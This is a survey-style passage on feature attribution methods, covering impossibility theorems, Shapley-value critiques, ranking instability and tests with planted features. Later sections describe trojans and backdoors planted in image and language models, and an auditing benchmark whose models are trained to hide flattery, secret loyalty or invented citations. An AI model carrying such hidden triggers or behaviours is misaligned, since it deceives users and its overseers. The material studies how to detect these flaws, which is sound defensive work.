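Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, treat the attribution as a direction in which to move. Suppose a person at input $x$ can move at most a distance $\delta$, and let $T(x)$ be the set of inputs within reach that give the person a good enough outcome. An attribution method is recourse sensitive if, whenever $T(x)$ is not empty,

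$$\phi(x)=\alpha\,(y-x)\quad\text{for some } y\in T(x)\text{ and some }\alpha>0.$$

This requirement is lenient because only the attribution's direction matters, any helpful direction satisfies it, and if no change within reach helps, the attribution can be anything. The other requirement is continuity, meaning $\phi(x)$ must not jump as $x$ changes.

Suppose a website accepts a passport photograph if the face is at least 1 unit lighter or darker than the background. Let $x$ be the difference in brightness, so the model accepts when $|x|\ge 1$, and suppose a person can change $x$ by at most 1. Someone at 0.1 can reach 1 but not $-1$, so the attribution there must be positive. Someone at $-0.1$ can reach $-1$ but not 1, so the attribution there must be negative. The same holds arbitrarily close to 0 on both sides, so a continuous attribution must equal 0 at $x=0$. A person there can reach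 both 1 and $-1$, but an attribution of zero points to neither. So no attribution method for this model can both be continuous and always point to a change that gets the photograph accepted.

The conflict arises only if the person at 0 can get a photograph accepted by moving. If people could move only 0.9, nobody within 0.1 of zero could get one accepted, and the attribution could pass smoothly through zero in that gap. If they could move 1.5, everyone between $-0.5$ and $0.5$ could succeed by moving in either direction. The attribution would still have to be negative below that band and positive above it, so it would be zero for someone inside the band, who could succeed by moving but would get no help from a zero attribution. The general proof constructs a similar model for any $\delta$ and any measure of benefit that depends only on the outputs before and after the move, provided that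 some change in output would satisfy the person and not moving would not. For models with many features, it places the same construction along a line.

The theorem does not assume completeness or linearity, so it covers every method that returns a single vector, including the gradient. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients are continuous, so each must fail to give recourse for some model. For $f(x)=x^2$, SmoothGrad gives $2x$, which is zero at $x=0$ although a move in either direction would raise the output. For $f(x)=e^{-x^2}$ with a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients gives $f(x)-1$, which is negative on both sides of zero. To lower the output, someone at 2 has to increase $x$ and someone at $-2$ has to decrease it, so the same sign cannot be right for both.

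Fokkema and colleagues tested the methods on 53 greyscale profile pictures, using a model that scores each picture by the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background. On one rejected picture, the gradient-based methods gave every pixel zero, SHAP gave every pixel a barely visible negative value, and LIME with hand-drawn regions gave every pixel a large positive value. None of these attributions is useful, because lightening or darkening the whole picture doesn't change the difference in brightness between the person and the background.

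One way round the theorem is to accept the jumps. A counterfactual explanation, which finds the nearest acceptable input, always gives recourse and jumps only where two acceptable inputs are tied for nearest. When the goal is to reach a preferred class, such points take up no volume, but people with very similar inputs on either side of them get very different advice. Another way is to use simple models. If the set of acceptable inputs is convex, every other input has a single nearest point in it, and that point moves continuously as the input moves. This covers linear classifiers but few of the models that need an explanation method. Explaining the decision in more abstract features, chosen so that the model is linear in them, can also help.

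The most promising proposal is to return a set of attributions. In the photograph example with a reach of 1.5, everyone between $-0.5$ and $0.5$ would be given both directions, and any two close neighbours would share at least one option. This suits the problem because people on different sides of zero may need opposite advice, which a continuous attribution could not show. Fokkema and colleagues also conclude that recourse should take priority over continuity when recourse is the goal.

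### Completeness and the local linear piece

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, argue that in general no method can both describe the model near the input and give attributions that add up to the output. In the earlier examples, the gradient did only the first and Integrated Gradients did only the second.

Piecewise linear models, such as ReLU networks, divide the input space into regions and compute $w_i\cdot x+b_i$ in region $i$. An attribution for such a model has *weak dependence* on the input if it is the same throughout each region and depends only on $w_i$ and $b_i$. The gradient has this property, since it equals $w_i$.

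If completeness means that the attributions sum to the change in output, the conflict is immediate, because the attributions are constant within a region while the output varies (unless all the region's weights are zero). Srinivas and Fleuret prove a stronger result by using a weaker definition of completeness, which requires only that some fixed formula can recover the change in output from the input, the baseline and the attributions at both. The gradient of a linear model meets this definition, because multiplying each weight by the feature's distance from the baseline and adding the products gives the change in output.

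Their proof counts parameters. With $D$ features, a linear piece has $D$ weights and a bias, which makes $D+1$ numbers, while an attribution has only $D$. Different pieces must therefore share an attribution, and the formula would have to return two different outputs from the same ingredients. For example, take the model $f(t)=t$ and a second model that follows $t$ up to 1, stays flat until 2, and then follows $t-1$. Both have slope 1 at the baseline 0 and slope 1 at $t=3$, but the output of one has risen by 3 and that of the other by 2. (Strictly, the counting argument also needs the attribution to vary continuously with the parameters. Otherwise a method could interleave the digits of two numbers and store both in one, though nobody could read the result.)

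Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate what the conflict means for Integrated Gradients, using the baseline $(0,0)$ and a model that computes $x_1+3x_2$ when both features are at most 1, $3x_1+x_2$ when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise.

| Input | Attribution from Integrated Gradients | Feature with the higher attribution | Weights near the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1.5,\,1.5)$ | $(2.5,\,3.5)$ | $x_2$ | $(3,\,1)$ |
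| $(2,\,2)$ | $(4,\,4)$ | neither | $(3,\,1)$ |
| $(4,\,4)$ | $(10,\,6)$ | $x_1$ | $(3,\,1)$ |

The ranking reverses even though the model treats the features the same way at all three inputs. This happens because $x_2$ has the larger weight on the part of the path below 1, which makes up two thirds of the path to $(1.5,1.5)$ but a quarter of the path to $(4,4)$.

The conflict disappears if the input and the baseline lie in the same linear piece, or if a ReLU network has no biases. For networks with biases, Srinivas and Fleuret propose giving the biases attributions of their own:

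$$f(x)=\nabla_x f\cdot x+\nabla_b f\cdot b.$$

These *full-gradients* recover the output exactly and stay constant, in the required sense, within each region. In the model with the flat stretch, they assign 3 to the input at $t=3$ and $-1$ to the biases together, which sum to the output of 2.

The drawback is that some of the credit goes to constants. For the levelling-off function $1-\max(0,\,1-x)$ at $x=2$, the whole output of 1 goes to a bias and none to $x$, which doesn't help much in judging whether $x$ mattered. Srinivas and Fleuret also fold the bias terms back onto the pixels to make a picture, but that leaves one number per pixel, so the theorem applies again. The best way to fold them depends on the test. Taking absolute values worked well when they removed pixels from photographs, but badly when the task was to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3.

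### Shapley values and irrelevant features

SHAP gives zero attribution to a feature that the model ignores everywhere. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) applies a stricter standard to SHAP, that a feature irrelevant to a particular prediction should not rank above a relevant one.

They define "bearing" through logic, for classifiers whose features and outputs are all 0 or 1. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. A sufficient set is minimal if no smaller set inside it is also sufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. An irrelevant feature also never appears in a minimal set of changes that would flip the prediction.

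One of their examples has four features. The output is 1 if $x_4=1$ and exactly one of $x_1,x_2,x_3$ is 0, and 0 otherwise. At the input $(1,1,1,1)$ the output is 0. Fixing the first three features at 1 guarantees that output, and any set of features that guarantees it must include all three, so $x_4$ is irrelevant. The output also flips if any one of the first three changes, but not if only $x_4$ does. Yet if absent features are equally likely to be 0 or 1, $x_4$ has the largest exact Shapley value, about $0.17$, compared with about $-0.12$ for each of the other three.

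The score comes from the orders in which $x_4$ does not join last. With every feature absent, the average output is 3/16. If $x_4$ joins first, fixing it at 1 raises the average to 3/8, an increase of 3/16. The increase is 1/4 if $x_4$ joins second or third, and 0 if it joins last. Each position is equally likely, so the average increase is 11/64, or about 0.17. Only the last case shows whether $x_4$ matters at this input, because all the other features then have their actual values.

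Conversely, a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero. Suppose the output equals $x_1$ when $x_3=0$ and $x_2$ when $x_3=1$. At $(1,1,1)$, the feature $x_3$ is relevant because fixing $x_2$ and $x_3$ is one minimal way to guarantee the output, but its Shapley value is zero.

Huang and Marques-Silva prove that an irrelevant feature can have the largest score for any number of features from four upwards. It is less clear how often this happens. For the milder fault of an irrelevant feature having a non-zero score, they prove that at least roughly $2^{2^{n-1}}$ of the $2^{2^n}$ functions of $n$ features are affected. For four features, that is about 250 out of 65,536, or less than half a per cent. They describe the bound as loose, and the true share could be much larger.

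Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, answered the objection that these are toy cases with yes-or-no features by finding the same faults in classifiers with more feature values and more than two classes. They also showed that irrelevant features never appear in the adversarial examples that change the fewest features. Using a single baseline input does not remove the difficulty, because the scores then depend only on the model's outputs for hybrids of the input and the baseline. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) points out that the model's behaviour at a third value of some feature can therefore change which features are relevant without changing any score.

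The reply that SHAP measures something different also applies here. The value 11/64 correctly measures how much $x_4$ moves the average output, averaged over all orders in which the features can join, and $x_4$ does matter at other inputs, such as $(0,1,1,1)$. Relevance is odd too, because a guarantee has to hold for every combination of values, including ones that never occur in practice. Calling the result a "refutation" of Shapley values is therefore too strong, since they still measure what they are defined to measure. It does refute the common assumption that the feature with the highest score decided the case.

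The original paper was not accepted at NeurIPS in 2023, and it recommends the public reviews to readers. Another group, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), also calls the relevance of the Shapley axioms to feature attribution debatable in *Beyond Shapley Values*. The 2025 version of *Towards trustable SHAP scores* lists alternatives from other researchers, including power indices, which political scientists use to measure voters' influence.

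The critics have not abandoned Shapley's formula. *The Explanation Game (2025)* rejects existing SHAP scores for uses that demand rigour, but keeps Shapley values and changes how they are computed. One way to do this is to let $v(S)$ be 1 if fixing the features in $S$ guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. An irrelevant feature then always scores zero, because adding it never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one. In the four-feature example, the other three features get one third each. But these scores sum to 1 instead of to the change in the output, so they are no longer complete in the usual sense. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, still present the use of Shapley values as a prime example of explanation without rigour.

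### Rankings that change under retraining

When a bank retrains its model, the most important feature may change from income to the debt-to-income ratio, even though accuracy stays the same. Caraker and colleagues trace this to correlated features. When two features carry nearly the same information, a model can rely on either.

Their theorem rests on the *Rashomon property*, named after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. A class of models has this property if, for any two features in the same correlated group, one model gives the first feature a higher attribution than the second and another model does the reverse. If the two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in a model swaps their attributions without changing the model's average error, so such models come in pairs of equal quality.

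The theorem concerns three properties of a ranking:

- It is *faithful* if it never places one feature above another when the model gives the other a higher attribution.
- It is *stable* if it is the same for every model in the class.
- It is *total* if it orders every pair of features without ties.

No ranking can be total, stable and faithful when the Rashomon property holds. A total ranking must place one of the two correlated features above the other, say $j$ above $k$. Because the ranking is stable, it places $j$ above $k$ for every model. But some model gives $k$ the higher attribution, and the ranking is not faithful to that model.

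Caraker and colleagues define faithfulness more strictly, so that $j$ must rank above $k$ whenever the model gives $j$ the higher attribution. This definition conflicts with stability directly, without needing totality, because it requires $j$ above $k$ for one model and $k$ above $j$ for another. It would also forbid the ties that they recommend. Their slogan, "pick two", makes sense only under the weaker definition.

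They also estimate how lopsided the attributions become in gradient boosting, which builds a model from decision trees that each correct the errors of the trees before. Whichever correlated feature the model uses first absorbs the information that the two share. If their correlation is $\rho$, only a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the other feature's variance is left to exploit. Caraker and colleagues assume that, over $T$ trees, the model splits on the leading feature $T/(2-\rho^2)$ times and on the other $(1-\rho^2)T/(2-\rho^2)$ times, and that attributions are proportional to splits. The ratio of the attributions is then

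$$\frac{\phi_{\text{first}}}{\phi_{\text{other}}}=\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

At a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives 5.26. The measured ratios of splits were much lower, at 1.99 for trees with a single split, 1.30 for trees of depth three and 1.90 for trees of depth six. At depth three, the ratio hardly changed with correlation. The formula, which the impossibility proof does not use, is therefore a poor guide to the size of the ratio, because it assumes split counts that are too extreme for real trees.

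Retraining does reorder features in practice. In a standard breast cancer dataset, the features "worst perimeter" and "worst area" have a correlation of 0.98, and across 50 boosted-tree models their order flipped at a rate of 48 per cent, close to the maximum of 50 per cent. Part of the instability came from using a different test set for each model. With one fixed test set, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102 out of 435. Highly correlated features can also keep a stable order. A consumer loan dataset had a pair with a correlation of 0.86 but no unstable pairs, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important.

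To find out how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets. They counted a dataset as unstable if more than 10 per cent of the models disagreed with the majority about which feature ranked higher in at least one pair with a correlation above 0.5. By this measure 52 datasets, or 68 per cent, were unstable. The share was 35 per cent for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 per cent for the rest.

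A dataset counts as unstable if it has a single unstable pair of features, so the survey does not show that the *most important* feature changed in 68 per cent of cases, although the paper's introduction suggests that it does. Caraker and colleagues call the figure a lower bound because a test with 20 models can fail to detect an unstable pair (they put the survey's statistical power at 60 per cent in one passage and 32 per cent in another). But the survey can also overcount. A pair whose order reverses in only 5 per cent of models has about a one in 13 chance of crossing the threshold with 20 models, and a dataset with hundreds of pairs has many chances to count as unstable by accident.

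In their simulated lending experiment with five correlated income features, 43 per cent of 6,602 rejected applicants got a different main reason for rejection depending on which of 25 models supplied the explanation.

They propose training many models, averaging the size of each feature's SHAP values across them, and reporting a tie when the averages are too close to separate. If $\Delta$ is the average gap between two features and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that gap from model to model, getting the order right 95 per cent of the time takes about $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ models. They recommend starting with 25, but the perimeter and area pair would need about 120. Averaging 25 models reduced that pair's flip rate only from 45 to 30 per cent. They report a rate of zero with 50 models, but this is probably an artefact, because they had only 50 models to draw from.

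Averaging also changes what is being explained. The tie describes what the training procedure tends to produce, but the applicant was rejected by one particular model, which may well have relied on income and hardly at all on the debt ratio. That model's attribution is the appropriate one for the applicant, while the average is better suited to claims about which features predict default in general.

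### If the model is fixed and open to inspection

| Conflict | Assumes | Rules out | Leaves open | Applies to one fully known model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recourse and continuity | People have limited reach, and different people need opposite changes | A single attribution vector that always points to a useful change and never jumps | Sets of attributions, methods that jump, convex sets of acceptable inputs | Yes |
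| Completeness and weak dependence | A piecewise linear model with biases | One score per feature that accounts for the output and is constant within each linear piece | Extra scores for biases, or giving up one property | Yes, if the scores must sum to the change in output |
| Shapley values and relevance | Absent features take random values, and relevance means belonging to a minimal sufficient set | Treating a high score as proof of relevance, or a zero score as proof of irrelevance | Other definitions of $v(S)$, direct logical tests | Yes |
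| Faithful, stable and total rankings | Models that rank correlated features in opposite orders | One ranking without ties that suits every model | Ties, or a separate ranking for each model | No |

The retraining theorem is the only one of the four that does not apply at all when there is a single model. Stability across models is then not at issue, and sorting the features by that model's attributions gives a ranking that is faithful and, barring exact ties, total. The theorem applies again as soon as someone generalises from one trained model to others.

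Recourse and continuity conflict even for someone who knows the model's output at every input. That person can list every useful change but cannot compress the list into one vector that varies continuously. Full access also cannot make constant scores sum to a varying output. Srinivas and Fleuret's looser version of completeness requires only that the output be recoverable from the scores. Someone with full access does not need to recover it this way, because they can read it directly.

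Huang and Marques-Silva's examples use complete truth tables, so nothing about the model is hidden. An inspector would compute the same misleading 0.17 for $x_4$, but could also check directly that fixing the other three features determines the prediction. The full table has 16 rows for four features, but would have about $10^{30}$ for 100 yes-or-no features. At that size, the inspector would need a method that exploits the model's structure, or a narrower question they could answer by running the model a few times.

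## Tests in which the model's true behaviour is known

The random-guessing theorem is about worst cases, which training might rarely produce. Researchers can check this on networks whose behaviour they know because they measured it directly or planted a feature that the network has to use.

### Small changes to ordinary inputs

Bilodeau and colleagues measured behaviour directly on eight standard datasets. Five were tables covering wine origin, credit approvals, chess outcomes, protein location in *E. coli* and abalone age. The other three were collections of images, showing handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). For each dataset they trained ten networks from different random seeds and sampled 20 test examples. To measure how the output depends on a feature, they made 20 copies of the example and changed only that feature, in even steps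 from 10 per cent of its range below the actual value to 10 per cent above.

For recourse, the correct answer is "increase" if the output is higher on average in the upper half of the copies than in the lower half. The test's answer is "increase" if the attribution is above a threshold. For spurious features, the model counts as sensitive to a feature if the output varies more across the copies than in 80 per cent of comparison cases. The test for this sensitivity uses only the absolute value of the attribution.

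A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how such a test performs as the threshold changes. The horizontal axis is the false positive rate, which is one minus specificity, and the vertical axis is sensitivity. Suppose the model is sensitive to 20 features out of 100. A threshold that flags 18 of the 20 and 72 of the other 80 gives the point (0.9, 0.9). Flagging 90 per cent of the features at random would give the same point on average, so the diagonal, where the two rates are equal, represents random guessing. A threshold that flags the same 18 and only 8 of the others gives (0.1, 0.9), close to the top left corner, where a perfect test lies. Bilodeau and colleagues used 40 thresholds for each curve.

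SHAP and Integrated Gradients stayed near the diagonal in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some tabular tasks but not on others. On images, every method was close to guessing. The results were similar for changes covering from 1 to 50 per cent of a feature's range. Because the curves average over features and examples, they show that poor performance was typical on these networks, whereas the theorem shows only that it is possible.

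Bilodeau and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients with two baselines, one setting every feature to zero (its mean in the rescaled tables) and the other setting every feature to its minimum. The minimum generally did better, although both were often near the diagonal. They add that a user cannot know the right baseline in advance without strong knowledge of the data and the model.

Linear models suggest one reason for the difference. Their attributions have the wrong sign for recourse whenever a feature is below its baseline value. The usual rule is therefore right only about half the time when the baseline is the mean or SHAP's training data, but always right when it is the minimum. The experiments read the sign without correcting for the baseline, which may explain some of the failure at recourse.

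The image results also need careful interpretation. Bilodeau and colleagues treated each pixel as a feature and sampled ten pixels for each test. Changing one pixel by a tenth of its range barely changes the output, and few users need to know the direction of that change. Most pixels in a handwritten digit are also black, and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives these pixels zero attribution. But the gradient uses no baseline, and it did no better. Bilodeau and colleagues conjecture that their tabular networks were simple enough for the slope at one point to predict the behaviour around it, and that the image networks were not.

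### Watermarks and trojans in images

The theorem places weaker limits on how well attributions can show whether a model uses a watermark at all. Researchers test this by adding a watermark to the training images with a particular label, so that the network learns to use it, and then checking whether the attributions highlight it.

It is hard to be sure that the network relies on the mark. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built an early benchmark around features of known relative importance, and found that some methods were more likely than others to assign too much importance to unimportant features. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, object that a network in such a test could reach high accuracy without using the intended feature. They therefore relabelled photographs of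 birds at random, then altered the images with one of the labels by blurring them, changing their brightness or hue, or adding noise or a watermark. Nothing else in the photographs predicts the label, so a network that ignores the alteration can expect only 50 per cent accuracy. Of their 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95 per cent accuracy.

In those 70 networks, almost all the attribution should fall on the region that the alteration can affect. SHAP came closest of the five methods tested, putting 69 per cent of its attribution there on average when the region covered 40 per cent of the image. A random map would put 40 per cent there. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, even though a network can use a missing watermark as evidence for the other label. SHAP also did better on more visible watermarks, which people are most likely to notice without help.

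In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted trojans, triggers that make a network give a particular wrong output. For example, pasting a smiley-face emoji into a photograph made one network classify it as a bullfrog 96 per cent of the time. They applied 16 attribution methods to images containing such patches and measured how well each method's attribution map correlated with the patch's location. The minimum standard was an edge detector, which finds outlines in the image without using the network. Only occlusion, which removes one part of the image at a time, consistently beat the edge detector. The gradient, LIME and three other methods beat it modestly on average, but Integrated Gradients did not.

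A map scores higher on this measure if it covers the whole patch, whereas a person might need only a few bright pixels inside the patch to become suspicious. The test also favours occlusion because the patches were compact. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion works poorly on features that are very small, very large or spread over several places. The test was easier for every method because each received an image that already contained the trigger. An engineer who has no such image cannot use attributions to find the trigger.

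### False alarms and human users

An attribution map that highlights a watermark is useful only if the method would not also highlight it when the network ignores the watermark. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) compared networks that rely on such a signal with networks that do not, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They counted a network as relying on a hospital tag if adding the tag switched more than 85 per cent of predictions to the class associated with it, and as normal if it switched fewer than 10 per cent. They then scored how similar each attribution map was to a map that highlights only the tag, with 1 meaning identical.

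| Method | Bone age, network relies on tag | Bone age, normal network | Dog breeds, network relies on tag | Dog breeds, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Guided Backprop is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. On dog breeds, the gradient map resembled the tag more when the network did not rely on the tag. Some of this attribution may be correct, because the 10 per cent limit applies only to switched predictions and a normal network might still respond to the tag a little. But a user who saw only the map would have trouble telling the two networks apart. None of the methods reliably showed when a network relied on a blurred background.

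Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Without an explanation, the median rating for a flawed classifier was 4. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3, whether or not participants had been warned about possible spurious features. The maps made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the classifier.

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) criticise the similarity measure and show that, on simple images, a heatmap of pure noise can score 0.965 against the correct map. They propose replacing the human user with a second classifier, which looks at an attribution map and judges whether the network being explained relies on a planted feature. For each feature, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, and used 70 of each kind to train the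 classifier. On Integrated Gradients maps from the remaining networks, the classifier was right 72 to 83 per cent of the time for one set of simple shapes and 99 to 100 per cent for another. In the second set, it was almost as accurate on images from unrelated classes that did not contain the planted feature, where a person would see nothing unusual in the map.

So attributions can contain information that people cannot see. This is consistent with the theorem, because the theorem allows for a very wide range of models, while the classifier had to distinguish between two narrow groups of networks with known training. The classifier also needed examples of networks with the same flaw, which an engineer looking for an unknown flaw would not have.

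### Planted words in text

The clearest success is on text. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) inserted artificial words into film reviews and online comments so that the words determined the label. In the simplest case, a single word was enough. In a second case, the word determined the label only if another special word was present, and in a third, the label depended on the order of two words. The trained models scored close to 100 per cent on test texts that contained the shortcut. Models without this training scored 50 per cent on the same texts, which confirms that nothing else in the texts predicted the label.

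Bastings and colleagues then counted how many of the planted words each method ranked at the top. They tested BERT, a transformer language model from 2018, and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word. The table gives the lowest and highest precision over nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, where 1 means the planted words always came top.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
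| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient, mean of the entries | 0.38–0.45 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient times Input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.67–1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients, padding baseline | 0.14–0.79 | 0.67–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

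These models represent each word as a long list of numbers (a vector), so the gradient for a word is also a vector, which the user has to reduce to one score. Using the gradient's norm as the score found the planted words in BERT almost every time, while averaging its entries failed more than half the time, probably because positive and negative entries cancel. Bastings and colleagues use this difference to explain why Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who averaged, had found single planted words only 12 to 13 per cent of the time.

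On BERT, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline scored exactly the same as Gradient times Input in all nine combinations. This is probably because BERT first rescales its embeddings to a standard size, so shrinking them towards zero hardly changes what the rest of the network receives. The path then never represents the absence of the word, which the baseline was meant to do. Scores mostly improved when the baseline replaced the words with BERT's mask symbol, which is a more meaningful comparison.

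Methods that worked well for one model or shortcut did not always work well for others. The length of the gradient worked best for BERT but scored only about 0.5 in most of the LSTM tests. On the LSTM, Gradient times Input found all the single-word shortcuts, but its precision fell to 0.35 on long film reviews when the shortcut needed two words. These figures come from one training run for each model, so small differences mean little.

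Zhou and colleagues ran a related test on attention weights, which show how strongly a network draws on each word and which people sometimes read as attributions. They gave each beer review a random label and changed all its articles to "the" or "a" according to that label. Although only the articles predicted the label, they received an average of 10.3 per cent of the attention over 11 training runs, compared with their 7.9 per cent share of the words.

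### What a planted answer can establish

Sarpong and Commey point out that people can mark the words they would use as evidence, but this does not show which words the model relied on. When researchers plant a feature and show that the network depends on it, they know at least one thing the model relied on. An attribution method that misses this feature has failed that test, whatever axioms it satisfies.

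It is harder to infer from a method's success on a planted flaw that it would find a natural one. Planted features can be unusually easy to find because they are often a single distinctive patch or word that predicts the label perfectly, whereas a spurious feature in a natural dataset may be only one of many weak influences. But natural flaws can also be easier to find than planted ones, as when a classifier relies on something as obvious as snow. Zhou and colleagues recommend that before explaining the real model, developers train one that is certain to use a known feature and check that their method finds it. The results from BERT and the LSTM suggest that this test model needs the same architecture as the real one and a similar kind of flaw.

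The correct attribution also depends on what the user wants to know. Zhou and colleagues expect a good explanation to leave out features that are unrelated to the target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* describes an exception, the suppressor variable, which has no statistical association with the target but helps a model predict it. For example, if one sensor records a signal plus noise and another records only the noise, subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal. The paper reports that SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients all give weight to such variables. Giving them weight is wrong if the user wants to know which features are associated with the target, but correct if the user wants to know which features the model uses.

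### Newer language models

Tests from 2025 and 2026 have added both successes and failures. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) planted actors' names in film reviews as shortcuts and traced how a language model processed them. The researchers then built an attribution method from the attention heads that directly changed the prediction, and it separated the planted names from other words better than the existing methods they tried. In an example from *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), "brilliant" contributed most to a trojaned model's judgement of a text until the trigger word "entirely" appeared and took most of the attribution. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026), attribution ranked the trigger word first in 499 of 500 cases on Qwen3-VL, although it explained a detector's alarm rather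 than the model's answer.

In all these successes, the trigger is a word. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) found that Integrated Gradients concentrated attribution on a planted trigger word but spread it over a wider region when the trigger was the length of the input. Scores for individual words cannot represent a property of the whole text, so a user might see that something odd happens in that region without learning what it is. *LLM Forensics* (2026) also reports that features inside a model can have high attribution scores even when changing them does not control the backdoor.

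Some planted behaviours may have no trigger. *AuditBench* (2026) uses language models trained to have hidden behaviours such as flattery, secret loyalty or inventing citations. It lets an AI investigator chat with the model and use one auditing tool at a time, and counts a success if any of the investigator's ten guesses describes the behaviour. This would be a harder test for an attribution method than the earlier ones, because there may be no particular word to highlight, and the investigator would still have to infer the behaviour from the highlighted words.

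## How often methods disagree on the same prediction

People who use attribution methods at work rarely have a planted feature to check the results against, so many run several methods on the same prediction and see whether they agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists from three American technology and finance companies, all of whom used methods such as LIME, SHAP or gradients daily. Almost always, 22 of them used more than one method to explain a prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The researchers recruited through groups and mailing lists for explainable machine learning, so these shares could be quite different among data scientists in general.

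The interviewees judged disagreement by comparing the rankings and signs of features, not the attribution values. All but one said that values from different methods are not directly comparable, since LIME returns the weights of a fitted linear model and SHAP returns shares of a total. Of the interviewees, 21 cared most about which features ranked highest, usually the top five or ten. Whether each top feature counted for or against the outcome mattered to 19, the order of the top features to 18, and the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score, to 16. One interviewee described two explanations of a loan denial, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards the denial and one in which it counted against it, and would have trusted the prediction only with the first.

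### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four of them look only at the $k$ features with the largest attributions, ignoring sign. Let $T_a$ and $T_b$ be the top $k$ features according to methods $a$ and $b$, and let $r_a(i)$ and $r_b(i)$ be the positions of feature $i$ in the two rankings. Then

$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{|T_a\cap T_b|}{k},\qquad \text{rank agreement}=\frac{|\{i\in T_a\cap T_b:\ r_a(i)=r_b(i)\}|}{k}.$$

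Sign agreement counts the shared features that have the same sign in both explanations, and signed rank agreement counts those with the same sign and the same position. The other two measures cover all the features, or any set the user chooses. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, which for $p$ features without ties is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i\bigl(r_a(i)-r_b(i)\bigr)^2}{p\,(p^2-1)},$$

and runs from $-1$ for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of all pairs of features that both methods put in the same order.

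Suppose two methods explain the same loan decision.

| Feature | Method A | Rank | Method B | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $0.50$ | 1 | $-0.90$ | 1 |
| Debt | $-0.30$ | 2 | $-0.40$ | 3 |
| Credit score | $0.20$ | 3 | $0.20$ | 4 |
| Savings | $0.10$ | 4 | $0.60$ | 2 |
| Age | $-0.05$ | 5 | $-0.10$ | 5 |

With $k=3$, the top features are income, debt and credit score for method A, and income, savings and debt for method B. The two lists share two of three features, so feature agreement is 2/3. Only income has the same position in both, so rank agreement is 1/3. The squared differences in rank sum to 6, which gives a rank correlation of $1-36/120=0.7$.

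The baseline for judging these values is the average score of two unrelated rankings, which is $k/p$ for feature agreement and $1/p$ for rank agreement. Requiring the signs to match as well halves both figures if the signs are random. The table gives these averages for the loan example and for two datasets that Krishna and colleagues used, one with 7 features and one with about 44 words per text.

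| Measure | Loan example | Unrelated rankings, 5 features, top 3 | Unrelated, 7 features, top 5 | Unrelated, 44 words, top 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Rank agreement | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Sign agreement | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Rank correlation | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

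The feature agreement of 0.67 is therefore hardly better than chance, while the rank correlation of 0.7 is well above it. Both methods rank income first, but signed rank agreement is zero because they disagree about whether income helped or hurt the applicant.

### Tables, news and photographs

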